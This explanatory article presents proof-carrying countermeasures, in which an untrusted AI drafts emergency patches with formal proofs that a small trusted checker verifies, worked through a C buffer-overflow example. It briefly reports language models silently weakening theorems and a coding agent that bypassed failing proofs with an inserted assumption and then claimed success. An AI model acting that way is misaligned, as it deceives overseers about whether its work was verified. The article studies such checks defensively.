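# Proof-carrying countermeasures: emergency defences drafted by AI and checked by a small trusted verifier

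## The problem of reviewing an emergency defence in time

A proof-carrying countermeasure is an emergency change to a computer system, a network or other infrastructure that comes with a machine-checkable proof that the change obeys rules fixed in advance. The change may be a software patch, a filter rule that drops certain traffic, a rerouting of data or power, or a deliberate cut in electrical load. An AI drafts both the change and the proof. A small program, which people wrote and examined long before the emergency, then accepts or rejects the pair. The operators have to trust this program and the rules, but not the AI.

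The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996 so that a computer could safely run programs from untrusted sources. The case for the scheme rests mostly on the time pressure that an emergency adds.

### Why review falls behind

An attacker using several hundred AI agents broke into a first victim through flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA* dates this intrusion to 31 August 2026, and the security company GreyNoise put the time from an empty workspace to the intrusion at just under four hours. The campaign went on to compromise at least 395 organisations, 11 of them within 26 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026).

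Defenders take longer to act. SC Media's commentary *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* points out that a change to a live system may need dependency checks, a trial on a staging copy, backups, a way to roll the change back, approvals and a maintenance window. The median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days, according to the 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, as cited in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. An organisation that knows it is under attack will presumably move faster than the median, but only by shortening or skipping some of those steps, each of which is meant to catch a kind of mistake.

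PaperCut's customers could install the emergency patches that the vendor had released in late August, but sometimes no fix exists. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a flaw named Dirty Frag, so that they could prepare patches together. Third parties who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In such cases somebody has to write a new fix while attacks are under way, and that fix has no record of running safely anywhere.

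A hurried fix can also do more damage than the attack. Emergency changes tend to run with high privileges, and defenders push them to many machines at once. A filter rule that matches too much traffic blocks the customers it was meant to protect, and cutting load in the wrong place can overload the remaining power lines. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* therefore argues against indiscriminate patching and for fast containment, with interim restrictions that people have approved beforehand.

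An AI that drafts a fix in minutes does not by itself solve the problem of reviewing that fix in time. Coding agents already produce code faster than people can review it (Philipp, 2026, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*), so faster drafting only lengthens the review queue.

### The scheme in five steps

1. **The defender fixes a safety policy.** This is a formal statement of what every accepted countermeasure must satisfy, for instance that a patch never writes to memory outside the area set aside for it. People write it, argue over it and test it before any emergency.
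2. **An incident occurs.** Monitoring equipment or an operator reports an attack or a failure, and the defender passes the details to the AI.
3. **The generator drafts a response and a certificate.** The generator is the untrusted AI. The certificate is data, sent with the countermeasure, that lets a machine confirm a stated property of it; here it is usually a formal proof. The generator may use any method it likes and discard any number of failed drafts.
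4. **The checker accepts or rejects.** The checker is a small trusted program that examines the certificate against the policy. It does not search for proofs itself.
5. **The defender's system deploys the response or uses a fallback.** If no draft passes in time, the system applies a cruder measure that people approved beforehand, such as closing access to the vulnerable function or switching the feature off.

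The gain comes from the first step, where people judge the policy once, in calm conditions, so that a machine can apply it to each response. The scheme therefore works only to the extent that someone can specify, before the emergency, what an acceptable response looks like. If a defender forgets to include a rule, the checker won't warn them that it is missing.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a framework that closely resembles steps three to five, for AI agents that book, pay and send documents on someone's behalf. Each action an agent requests must carry a proof that it keeps to an agreed contract. A program named the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof passes. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason as an error message and can try again. The fallback matters because a defender under attack may have time for only a few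 attempts, whereas an agent arranging a trip can make several.

The fallback also needs checking. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), a controller carries out only steps that a trusted verifier has accepted. If the verifier rejects the first proposed step, a separate trusted component supplies a repair, which the verifier checks before the controller applies it. The safety theorem holds however bad the proposals are, but it assumes that an acceptable repair always exists. That assumption is often reasonable for a website, because the operator can take a page offline. It is harder to justify for a hospital network or a power grid, where switching things off is itself dangerous.

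### What a proof is, and why its author does not matter

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language. Each statement is either a premise or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the last is the claim. A small case, adapted from Philipp, has two switches, A and B, and four premises:

1. A is on or B is on.
2. A is on or B is off.
3. A is off or B is on.
4. A is off or B is off.

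The claim is that no setting of the switches satisfies all four. The proof has two further lines, each with a note of the lines it uses:

5. A is on (from 1 and 2).
6. Contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4).

To check line 5, a program supposes that A is off. Premise 1 then forces B on, and premise 2 fails, so A must be on. To check line 6, the program takes A as on. Premise 3 then forces B on, and premise 4 fails. The program doesn't have to search for these steps because the notes list which lines to use.

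With two switches, one could try all four settings. With 300 switches there are 2³⁰⁰ settings, more than any computer could try, but a checker could still go through a proof line by line, with work that depends on the proof's length. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, which the generator carries out. The checker can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a verifier for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the size of its input.

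The switch example also shows why certificates suit safety claims in particular. If some setting satisfied all the premises, anyone could confirm it by checking that setting, but no single example can confirm that no such setting exists. Most safety claims are of this second kind, for example that no message makes this routine overwrite memory, or that no packet gets past this filter.

The check does not depend on who wrote the proof. Line 5 either follows from lines 1 and 2 or it does not, even if the author is careless or has been taken over by the attacker. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A hostile generator can withhold a proof from a sound checker or waste time with bad ones, but it cannot get a false claim accepted. A checker is complete if it accepts every true claim of a given kind. Practical checkers are often incomplete, so a rejection does not mean that the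 countermeasure is unsafe. In Philipp's system, a verdict of "not certified" establishes nothing about the countermeasure.

A dishonest author can still get past the verifier by proving a different claim. Language models sometimes weaken a theorem without saying so to make it easier to prove, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a researcher's account of having an AI agent write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that bypassed failing proof steps by inserting an assumption and then reported success. The remedy is to prevent the generator from choosing the claim. In the framework of Ciliberto and colleagues, the Airlock derives the statement that the agent must prove and accepts no unproved assumptions.

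This leaves the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to mean what it appears to mean. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* includes only the specification and the proof checker, assuming the compiler has its own correctness proof. Philipp's longer list for a working system includes the programs that read input files, the code that prints the verdict and some of the compilers, but it does not consider attacks on the hardware or the operating system. The longer list is the better guide for an emergency system, because such a system must also read a policy, a certificate and a description of the live system correctly.

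### A running example

Suppose a server contains the following routine, written in the programming language C. It receives a message and a number `n`, and copies `n` bytes of the message into a 128-byte buffer, which is a reserved stretch of memory.

```c
int handle(const unsigned char *msg, size_t n)
{
    unsigned char buf[128];
    memcpy(buf, msg, n);      /* copies n bytes; n is never tested */
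    return process(buf, n);
}
```

The sender controls `n`. If `n` is 200, the routine writes 72 bytes past the end of the buffer, over whatever the program keeps there, and an attacker who chooses those bytes with care may be able to take over the server. The emergency patch adds one test before the copy:

```c
int handle(const unsigned char *msg, size_t n)
{
    unsigned char buf[128];
    if (n > 128) return -1;   /* refuse messages that do not fit */
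    memcpy(buf, msg, n);
    return process(buf, n);
}
```

Under the relevant clause of the safety policy, the copy must never write outside `buf`. A certificate for the patch must prove this for every value of `n`.

### Other ways to decide whether to trust a fix

A competent programmer would approve this patch at a glance, and might also ask something no policy mentions, such as whether any customer legitimately sends longer messages. Human reviewers are good at raising such questions, but they can't keep up when a response runs to thousands of changed lines or must go out within minutes. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly argue that a person who has to approve every action of an AI agent loses much of the benefit of delegating.

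Testing is faster but covers only the cases somebody chose. Suppose the generator had written `n > 129` by mistake. Tests with 64 and 200 bytes would pass, but a message of 129 bytes would still write one byte too far. No proof of the policy clause exists for that version, so a sound checker would reject it. However, tests exercise the real system, including parts that the formal description leaves out. A defender with a few spare minutes would therefore do well to run some on a response that the checker has accepted.

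Code signing certifies where a patch came from, because a digital signature shows that the sender held a certain key. But a vendor can sign a faulty patch, and *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) stresses that a signature cannot establish that an action will be correct or safe.

Sandboxing blocks a program's forbidden operations as it runs. It needs no proof, but the checks slow every run, and stopping a program halfway may leave the emergency unresolved. It also offers little protection when a permitted operation can itself do harm. For example, a load cut is meant to disconnect customers, and a sandbox that allows the cut cannot detect whether it disconnects the wrong ones. A proof can in principle address this, provided that the policy specifies which customers must not be disconnected and the formal description of the grid is accurate.

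### Who has proposed proofs for AI outputs

Tegmark and Omohundro made the broad case in 2023 that AI systems, including ones that nobody understands, should have to supply proofs that the actions they recommend are safe. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker. They concede that some components "don't yet exist", and their extension of proof to the physical world is still disputed.

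Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) describe a narrower and more exact version, called proof-carrying output, in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a program can always evaluate to yes or no. An AI output *y* complies with the rule for signed inputs *x* exactly when φ(*x*, *y*) = 1, and the AI must return a proof of this with its answer. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, rule, output, proof, checker version and time in an append-only ledger, so that an auditor can later establish what the user relied on and when. The scheme does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the rule itself. Leaving out the authenticity of the inputs is serious in an emergency, because an attacker may well be feeding the defender false readings.

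Related proposals differ mainly in what the proof is attached to. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, in *Vision Paper*, propose that a language model on a powerful server return each code completion with a proof that it satisfies a chosen safety property. The user's weaker machine can then check the proof. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2025), in *Certificates in AI*, use the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that return verifiable certificates with their results.

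None of these works describes a deployed system that performs all five steps in an emergency. Avni and colleagues present case studies on tax computation, the compliance of autonomous vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. Ciliberto and colleagues work through the example of a family's travel booking, with one agent under one contract.

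## How proof-carrying code works

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted to let an operating system run untrusted machine code inside its kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and can access all of the machine's memory, so one stray write there can corrupt any of it. Existing protections either slowed the untrusted code down or relied on trusting whoever had written or compiled it. Necula and Lee instead required a proof that the code was safe. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* explained in full how the method handles loops and proved that the method is sound.

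The method involves a host, which receives code and runs it, and a producer, which supplies the code. In the emergency scheme, the defender's system is the host and the generator is the producer. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The host publishes its safety policy.
2. The producer writes the code and attaches a short statement, called an invariant, to each loop.
3. The producer computes the verification condition, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
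4. The producer proves this formula and sends the code, the invariants and the proof.
5. The host computes the verification condition again, from the code it has received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula.
6. If it does, the host runs the code as often as it likes without further checks.

Because of the fifth step, the producer cannot choose which claim to prove.

### What the host publishes

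The policy has two main parts, the safety rules and the interface. The safety rules list the operations that foreign code may perform and the condition that must hold before each one. The interface specifies what the host guarantees when it calls the code (the precondition) and what must hold when the code returns (the postcondition). The host also sets the rules of inference that a proof may use.

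One of Necula and Lee's examples is a kernel table in which each entry consists of a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Let rd(*a*) mean that address *a* is safe to read, wr(*a*) that it is safe to write, and *r* the address of the tag, with the data word eight bytes further on. The core of the precondition is then:

rd(*r*) and rd(*r* + 8) and (if the tag at *r* is not 0, then wr(*r* + 8))

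Memory protection that opens or closes whole regions can't enforce a permission that depends on a neighbouring value, such as a tag that marks whether the data word next to it is writable. With a proof, the host can enforce this permission without slowing the program down. Necula and Lee certified a seven-instruction program that adds one to the data word if the tag allows it, and the host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

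The exact definition of "safe" uses an imaginary processor that behaves like the real one, except that it tests rd before every memory read and wr before every write, and halts if a test fails. A program is safe if it never causes the imaginary processor to halt this way. The proof shows that every test would succeed, so the real processor can run the program without the tests and behave the same way.

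### From code to formula

The host and the producer compute the verification condition by working backwards from the end of the program. At each instruction, they use the rule for that kind of instruction to work out what must be true just before it for the rest of the program to run safely.

| Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
| Assignment, `x := e` | The next instruction's formula, with *e* in place of *x* |
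| Memory read, `x := mem[a]` | rd(*a*), and the next instruction's formula with the contents of *a* in place of *x* |
| Memory write, `mem[a] := e` | wr(*a*), and the next instruction's formula with the memory updated at *a* |
| Branch, `if c goto L` | If *c* is true, the formula at *L*; if *c* is false, the next instruction's formula |
| Return | The postcondition |
| Loop invariant, `INV I` | *I* itself |

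If *x* ≤ 10 must hold after the instruction `x := x + 1`, then *x* + 1 ≤ 10 must hold before it. The assignment rule produces this formula by substituting *x* + 1 for *x* in *x* ≤ 10.

Loops need the last rule because a backward computation would otherwise go round the loop without end. An invariant is a statement that is true every time execution reaches a certain point in the loop. When the computation arrives at that point, it takes the invariant as the formula and stops. In exchange, the producer has to prove separately that the invariant is strong enough for everything that comes after it. Writing *F*ₖ for the formula at line *k*, the verification condition for the whole program is:

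For all values of the variables: (precondition ⇒ *F*₁) and, for each invariant *I* at line *k*, (*I* ⇒ *F*ₖ₊₁)

The arrow means "implies". Necula's implementation requires an invariant at every point the program jumps back to, so the host can compute the condition in a single pass, without search or ingenuity.

### The patched buffer routine, worked through

With the library call `memcpy` written out as a loop, the patched routine from the running example is:

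```text
 1   if n > 128 goto 10
 2   i := 0
 3   INV  0 ≤ i ≤ n  and  n ≤ 128
 4   if i ≥ n goto 9
 5   t := msg[i]
 6   buf[i] := t
 7   i := i + 1
 8   goto 3
 9   return            (the copy is complete)
10   return -1         (the message is refused)
```

For simplicity, the routine ends when the copy is complete, and the postcondition is "true", which always holds. The precondition is that *n* is not negative. Let *len* be the number of bytes the message actually contains. The sender chooses *n*, so *len* may be smaller than *n*. Suppose the policy is that writing `buf[i]` is safe when 0 ≤ *i* < 128, and reading `msg[i]` is safe when 0 ≤ *i* < *len*.

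Working upwards from line 10, the rules give:

```text
F10 = true
F9  = true
F8  = 0 ≤ i ≤ n  and  n ≤ 128             (the invariant at line 3)
F7  = 0 ≤ i+1 ≤ n  and  n ≤ 128           (i+1 in place of i)
F6  = 0 ≤ i < 128  and  F7                (the write must be safe)
F5  = 0 ≤ i < len  and  F6                (the read must be safe)
F4  = if i < n then F5                    (if i ≥ n, only F9 = true is needed)
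F3  = 0 ≤ i ≤ n  and  n ≤ 128             (the invariant)
F2  = 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n  and  n ≤ 128             (0 in place of i)
F1  = if n ≤ 128 then F2                  (if n > 128, only F10 = true is needed)
```

The verification condition has two parts. The entry part is that the precondition implies *F*₁: for every *n* ≥ 0, if *n* ≤ 128, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ *n* and *n* ≤ 128. This is plainly true. The patch makes a difference here, because without the test in line 1, the entry part would require every non-negative *n* to be at most 128, which is false for *n* = 200.

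The loop part is that the invariant implies *F*₄. The producer may assume 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, *n* ≤ 128 and *i* < *n*, and must derive three things:

- **The invariant still holds after one more round**, so 0 ≤ *i* + 1 ≤ *n*. Since *i* is a whole number below *n*, *i* + 1 is at most *n*. Addition on a 64-bit processor wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, and the host's proof rules have to reflect that, but here *i* is far too small for it to matter.
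- **The write is safe**, so 0 ≤ *i* < 128. This follows from *i* < *n* and *n* ≤ 128.
- **The read is safe**, so 0 ≤ *i* < *len*. Nothing in the assumptions mentions *len*. If a ten-byte message arrives with *n* = 100, then at *i* = 10 all the assumptions hold and *i* < *len* is false.

The third claim is false, so it has no proof and the host rejects the patch. The patch stops the overflow, but it still lets the routine read past the end of the message.

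The obligation about *len* arises only because the policy covers reads. The policy clause in the original example forbade only writes outside `buf`. Under that clause, line 5 adds no condition, the other claims can still be proved, and the host accepts the same patch. If a sender then claims 100 bytes for a ten-byte message, the server also copies the next 90 bytes of memory. If `process` sends part of the buffer back, the reply may include another customer's data.

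The generator can repair the patch by passing *len* to the routine, refusing messages for which *n* exceeds *len*, and adding *n* ≤ *len* to the invariant. The read is then safe because *i* < *n* ≤ *len*. The invariant must include *n* ≤ *len* even though the new test has already established it, because the proof of the loop part starts only from the invariant. Alternatively, the host's interface could guarantee that *n* never exceeds *len*. The routine would then not need a second test, but other code in the server would have to uphold the guarantee.

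The host doesn't need to trust the invariant, although it comes from the producer. If line 1 had the mistaken test `n > 129`, no invariant would get the patch accepted. The entry part would require that *n* ≤ 129 implies *n* ≤ 128, which fails at 129. The generator could fix the entry part by loosening the invariant to *n* ≤ 129, but then the write would no longer be provably safe, because *i* could be 128.

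### Why a valid proof is enough, even after tampering

Necula's soundness proof follows the program one step at a time. For each kind of instruction, Necula shows that if the instruction's formula is true in the current state, the imaginary processor can execute the instruction without halting at a failed test, and the next instruction's formula will be true. The precondition makes the first formula true, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. If the program returns, the postcondition holds.

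The theorem does not guarantee that the program ever returns. If line 7 were missing from the repaired routine, *i* would stay at zero and the server would copy the first byte of the message for ever. That version would still pass the check, because repeatedly copying one byte into the buffer breaks no memory rule. This is a serious gap for an emergency patch, so a defender would want the policy to require termination as well.

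Suppose an attacker intercepts the patch on its way to the host. If the attacker raises the limit in line 1 from 128 to 256, the host computes a new entry condition from the altered code, namely that *n* ≤ 256 implies *n* ≤ 128. The old proof does not establish this, and no other proof can. If the attacker alters the proof instead, the host rejects it because either some step no longer follows or the proof establishes a different formula. An attacker could get a change through by lowering the limit to 64 and supplying a matching proof, but the altered routine would still obey the policy. Necula and Lee conclude that any tampering is "either detected or harmless".

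"Harmless" here means only that the code still obeys the policy. An attacker could replace the whole patch with a routine that rejects every message by returning −1. It would be trivial to prove that this routine obeys a policy about memory, but the server would no longer serve any customers. A digital signature from the generator would expose the substitution. The signature is not evidence of safety, so a defender who needs the patch to be both safe and functional can use it alongside the proof. If the attacker has taken over the generator, the signature does not help, and the defender needs a policy that also specifies which messages the server must continue to accept.

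### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which are small routines that examine each packet arriving from the network and determine whether an application should receive it. Running the filter inside the kernel avoids passing unwanted packets to the application.

Their policy let a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. It forbade changes to registers that the kernel relies on, and it forbade all backward jumps so that every filter would finish. The kernel in turn guaranteed that each packet was at least 64 bytes long and did not overlap the scratch memory.

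They wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time:

- **Filter 1** accepts all packets that use the Internet Protocol (IP).
- **Filter 2** accepts IP packets from one given network.
- **Filter 3** accepts packets exchanged between two given networks, either IP packets or those of the address-lookup protocol ARP.
- **Filter 4** accepts packets of the transport protocol TCP that are addressed to a given port.

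Filter 4 has to compute where the port number is, because the length of the IP header varies. It takes a four-bit length from the packet, multiplies it by 4 and adds 16. The result can be as large as 76, but the kernel guarantees only 64 bytes. A filter that read at the computed position without first comparing it with the packet's length would have no proof. This is the same kind of mistake as omitting the test on *len*, because the program uses an unchecked number from the sender to decide where to read.

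| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 8 | 15 | 47 | 28 |
| Code and proof together (bytes) | 385 | 516 | 1,024 | 814 |
| Time to check (milliseconds) | 0.78 | 1.07 | 2.35 | 1.71 |
| Memory to check (kilobytes) | 5.5 | 8.7 | 24.6 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The checking times come from a 175-megahertz workstation, so a current machine would presumably take far less time. Necula and Lee wrote the proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a language in which checking a proof amounts to checking that an expression has the right type. The checker was about five pages of C code, and later researchers made the trusted part even smaller.

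To measure running speed, they replayed 200,000 packets recorded on a busy university network and compared their filters with three alternatives. The certified filters ran about ten times as fast as those of the BSD Packet Filter, whose interpreter checks each memory access as it happens. They ran about 25% faster than the same assembly code with Software Fault Isolation, which inserts extra tests before memory operations. Necula reports that they ran twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3.

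These comparisons are not entirely even. The certified filters beat Modula-3 and the interpreter partly because they were written in hand-tuned assembly code, and the fault-isolation filters worked under a looser rule that let them read the whole 2,048-byte block containing the packet. But the proofs also explain part of the gain. A proof can use any fact in the interface, while the Modula-3 compiler could not use the kernel's guarantee of 64 bytes and so kept many unnecessary tests.

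The certified filters were slower to start because their proofs had to be checked first. Filter 4 made up for this delay after 1,200 packets when compared with the interpreter, 10,500 with Modula-3 and 28,000 with fault isolation. The recorded network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets is about 28 seconds of traffic.

For emergency defence, checking time matters more than running speed, because a host that can check a new filter in a few milliseconds can check every draft the generator produces. But these programs were tiny, with at most 47 instructions, and the policy was simple, so they are weak evidence about a patch of thousands of lines.

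### What the method left open

Proofs took far longer to find than to check. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they call "a toy", needed 5 to 10 seconds for a filter when it succeeded unaided, at least two thousand times as long as the host needed to check the result. When the prover got stuck, the programmer had to add a new fact about arithmetic. The prover stored these facts and after a while handled most practical filters without help. However, a new fact is useful only if the host accepts it too, and a false one among the host's rules could make false claims provable. Necula admits he chose the arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", adding them as the need arose.

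Loops were harder to certify. Necula and Lee also certified a routine that computes the checksum of an IP header, with 39 instructions and one loop. Checking the proof took 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the standard version in the kernel. But their system could not find the loop's invariant, so they had to write it by hand. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every safe program. The producer needs a statement that is true on every round, implies its own truth on the next round and is strong enough to prove each memory access safe. In the buffer example, 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* alone would be true on every round, but it would not prove that the write is safe.

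A producer who cannot find an invariant can change the program instead. If the copy loop tested *i* < 128 immediately before each write, the write would be safe regardless of what the invariant established about *n*. Necula and Lee mention this option but never needed it for their filters. It could be valuable in an emergency, when getting a patch sooner usually matters more than a slight loss of speed. But the producer must still decide what the routine does when the added test fails, and a routine that silently truncates messages may cause problems elsewhere.

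For some policies, the invariants are easy to find. Necula's second case study added an assembly-language routine to a system for the programming language ML, under a policy that every value must keep its declared type. The invariant there lists the types of the values in use at a given point in the program, information a compiler already has. Necula therefore expected compilers to produce the proofs as they translated programs. Necula's later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes such a system for Java, with about 150 proof rules, and reports that the approach has scaled to very large programs. However, a compiler can pass on only the guarantees that the programming language already provides. No programming language guarantees that a patch will continue to accept a hospital's messages, so somebody would still have to find a proof of that.

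In 1996 Necula and Lee called the automation of proofs one of the most serious obstacles to widespread use of their method. The host gained the safety, but the producer had to write invariants and guide a theorem prover, which few programmers could do. Linux later also let outside code run in its kernel, but without requiring a proof. The kernel analyses each extension itself, and Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* that it rejects some safe ones as a result.

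An AI that writes invariants and proofs would do much of the producer's work. An AI agent has written a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days, which suggests that this is becoming realistic, but four days is too slow for most emergencies. Necula saw an advantage in letting producers do the hard work in advance, with costly tools and human help if necessary, but the producer of an emergency patch has to find the proof during the attack.

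## What a certificate can say about a countermeasure

A policy that covers only memory would accept a routine that rejects every message, so a defender's policy needs further clauses. Some of the properties a defender would want can be stated exactly and proved with manageable effort. Others can be proved only by assuming something about the attacker or the network that may be wrong, and a few cannot be stated exactly.

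Four versions of the buffer patch help to show what each property contributes. Each adds one line before the copy, where `len` is the number of bytes the message actually contains:

```c
if (n > 128 || n > len) return -1;   /* full patch         */
if (n > 64  || n > len) return -1;   /* 64-byte patch      */
return -1;                           /* reject-all patch   */
if (n > 128) return -1;              /* over-reading patch */
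```

The defender wants the full patch. The 64-byte patch rejects some messages that would have fit, and the reject-all patch rejects every message. The over-reading patch prevents the overflow but doesn't compare `n` with the length of the message.

### Properties of a single run

The host's rules already define memory safety. For every input and at every step, rd(*a*) must hold for each address *a* that the routine reads, and wr(*a*) for each address that it writes. This rules out only the over-reading patch. Proofs cover memory safety better than any other property a defender wants, because the rules follow from the layout of memory and hardly change from one emergency to the next.

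Confinement limits a response to named files, hosts or accounts. For example, if attackers have stolen passwords, the response might be a script that locks accounts. The certified statement could be that in every run, the script calls lock(*u*) only if the account *u* is on the list of compromised accounts and does not belong to the administrators who would have to undo the lock.

Kamran and colleagues show how to prove such statements. They gather all operations with outside effects into one interface, attach a precondition to each, and require the AI to prove that the precondition holds wherever its code calls the operation. In their case study, GPT-4 had to append a file name from an outside source to the path of a user's documents folder. Its ordinary Python code accepted `../../etc/passwd`, a name that leads out of the folder. When it used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier,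 its first attempt produced code with a proof that no such name gets through.

That is a single small task, and the guarantee holds only if all code reaches the file system through the interface and the precondition matches what the defender means. For example, a rule against `..` in file names constrains only the text of the name. On many systems a link inside the folder can point outside it, so a name without `..` may still lead out. Proofs cover confinement well when the defender can list the operations and their permitted targets.

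A time bound limits the routine to at most *B* instructions on every input. To prove it, the generator supplies a quantity that decreases on each pass through the loop and cannot drop below zero, here *n* − *i*. With the full patch, the simplified routine executes at most 5*n* + 5 instructions, so never more than 645. If the generator omits the step that increases *i*, the quantity stays the same and the proof fails, so the bound rules out the version that copies the first byte for ever. Memory bounds work the same way, with bytes in place of instructions. Neither proof gives a time in milliseconds, which also depends on the processor and the server's other work.

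### Properties that compare two runs

Preservation of service compares the old routine with the new one:

For every input *x* in Permitted, new(*x*) = old(*x*)

The statement can't cover all inputs, because the new routine would then have to reproduce the vulnerability. In the example, a message is permitted if *n* is at most 128 and at most *len*. The 64-byte patch fails because it refuses a complete 100-byte message that the old routine processed. The reject-all patch fails too. The proof for the full patch is short, because the added test is false on a permitted message and both routines then execute the same instructions. The over-reading patch also passes, since it over-reads only on messages outside the permitted set.

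The weak point is the definition of that set. If its author bases it on a week of logs in which no message exceeded 60 bytes, the 64-byte patch passes, and the first customer to send 100 bytes loses service. Some responses, such as a load cut, have to interrupt service to work, so the policy must specify who keeps it. Proofs cover this property well for small changes if the defender knows what legitimate use looks like.

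Secrecy compares two runs of the same routine. Let *h* be the part of memory that the sender must not learn about:

For every input *x* and all contents *h*₁ and *h*₂, reply(*x*, *h*₁) = reply(*x*, *h*₂)

Suppose `process` sends the buffer back, and someone sends the over-reading patch a ten-byte message with *n* = 100. Two servers that differ only in the data next to the message will then give different replies. One reply alone wouldn't reveal this, because nothing in it marks which bytes are secret, so a verification condition that follows one run can't express secrecy directly. A common remedy is to treat two copies of the program as one larger program and prove that their replies agree. Unless the model includes time, such a proof covers only the content of the replies, and an attacker can still learn something if the response time depends on the secret.

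Reversibility requires an undo step that restores the earlier configuration:

For every configuration *s*, undo(apply(*s*)) = *s*

An emergency response might replace a firewall's rules with a short list. If it overwrites the old rules, firewalls that had different rules end up in the same state, and an undo step has no record of which rules to restore. If it saves a copy first, reversibility is easy to prove. All four patches are reversible because the operator can reinstall the old routine, although that also brings back the vulnerability. The proof covers only the configuration, so undoing a response doesn't recover a message that the server refused or data that it leaked. Restoring a saved copy also deletes any changes that administrators have made since it was saved.

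### Recovery and probability

Eventual recovery means that in every run there is a time *t* after which the service stays up. No observation can refute this, because a server that has been down for a week may still come back tomorrow. This also makes the guarantee of little use to a defender, who needs a deadline. Avni and colleagues restrict their scheme to rules with bounded quantifiers or a finite time horizon, which allows "the server answers again within 600 seconds" but not "the server answers again at some point". Even with a deadline, the proof has to assume something about the attacker, for instance that nobody can crash the server faster than it restarts.

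A certificate can put an upper bound, ε, on the probability of a bad outcome. Suppose an overloaded server drops a tenth of all requests at random, and each customer's program tries five times. If the drops are independent, all five attempts fail with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The arithmetic is easy to certify, but drops tend to come in bursts during a flood of traffic, so a customer who fails once is likely to fail again.

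The guarantee is much firmer when the probability comes from the defender's own random numbers. If a response requires each session to present a random 64-bit code, an attacker who makes 2²⁰ guesses (about a million) succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁴. This assumes only that the random numbers are good and nobody has stolen the code.

### Staying within bounds and stopping the threat

The table applies these properties to the four patches. It omits confinement, recovery and probability because the routine is too simple for them to matter. The secrecy row assumes that `process` reads only the bytes it receives.

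| | Full | 64-byte | Reject-all | Over-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No write outside `buf` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No read outside the message | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| At most 645 instructions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reply independent of other memory | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Operator can restore the old routine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same reply to every permitted message | yes | **no** | **no** | yes |
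| Refuses every message with *n* > 128 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Refuses every message with *n* > *len* | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The reject-all patch fails only one row. A response can easily satisfy a rule of the form "the response never does X" by doing almost nothing, so a policy made up of such rules admits useless responses. Adding a clause that requires blocking the attack doesn't exclude the reject-all patch, because a server that refuses every message also refuses the malicious ones. Leaving the vulnerable routine unchanged preserves service but doesn't block the attack. To exclude both responses, the policy needs a clause that requires preserving service as well as the one about the attack.

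"The response stays within bounds" and "the response stops the threat" are separate claims, but people easily mistake a proof of one for a proof of the other. The clauses on memory, confinement, time, secrecy, reversibility and service all set bounds. Effectiveness requires a separate statement that the response prevents the damage for every course of action in the set Attack, which somebody has to define.

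The buffer overflow is unusually easy to describe, because the defender can define the attack by its effect, a write outside `buf`, without knowing which bytes the attacker sends. A proof of memory safety then rules out every attack that depends on overflowing this buffer, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't cover attacks that get in through a different routine.

In the first hours of an incident, the defender may know only that files are disappearing. A certificate can then establish that a response stays within bounds, but the defender has to deploy the response to see whether it stops the attack. The bounds are still valuable, because the defender can risk trying several responses after learning the worst each one can do.

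### What resists formal statement

Proportionality requires that a response do no more harm than the threat justifies. A policy can set a numerical limit, for example that a load cut disconnects at most 5% of customers for at most 30 minutes, and a certificate can prove, relative to a model of the grid, that a countermeasure stays within that limit. However, a 5% limit may be far too cautious if the alternative is a national blackout, and far too permissive if the attack is a nuisance. Judging whether the limit is proportionate requires forecasting what the attack would otherwise do and deciding how much one person's loss counts against another's.

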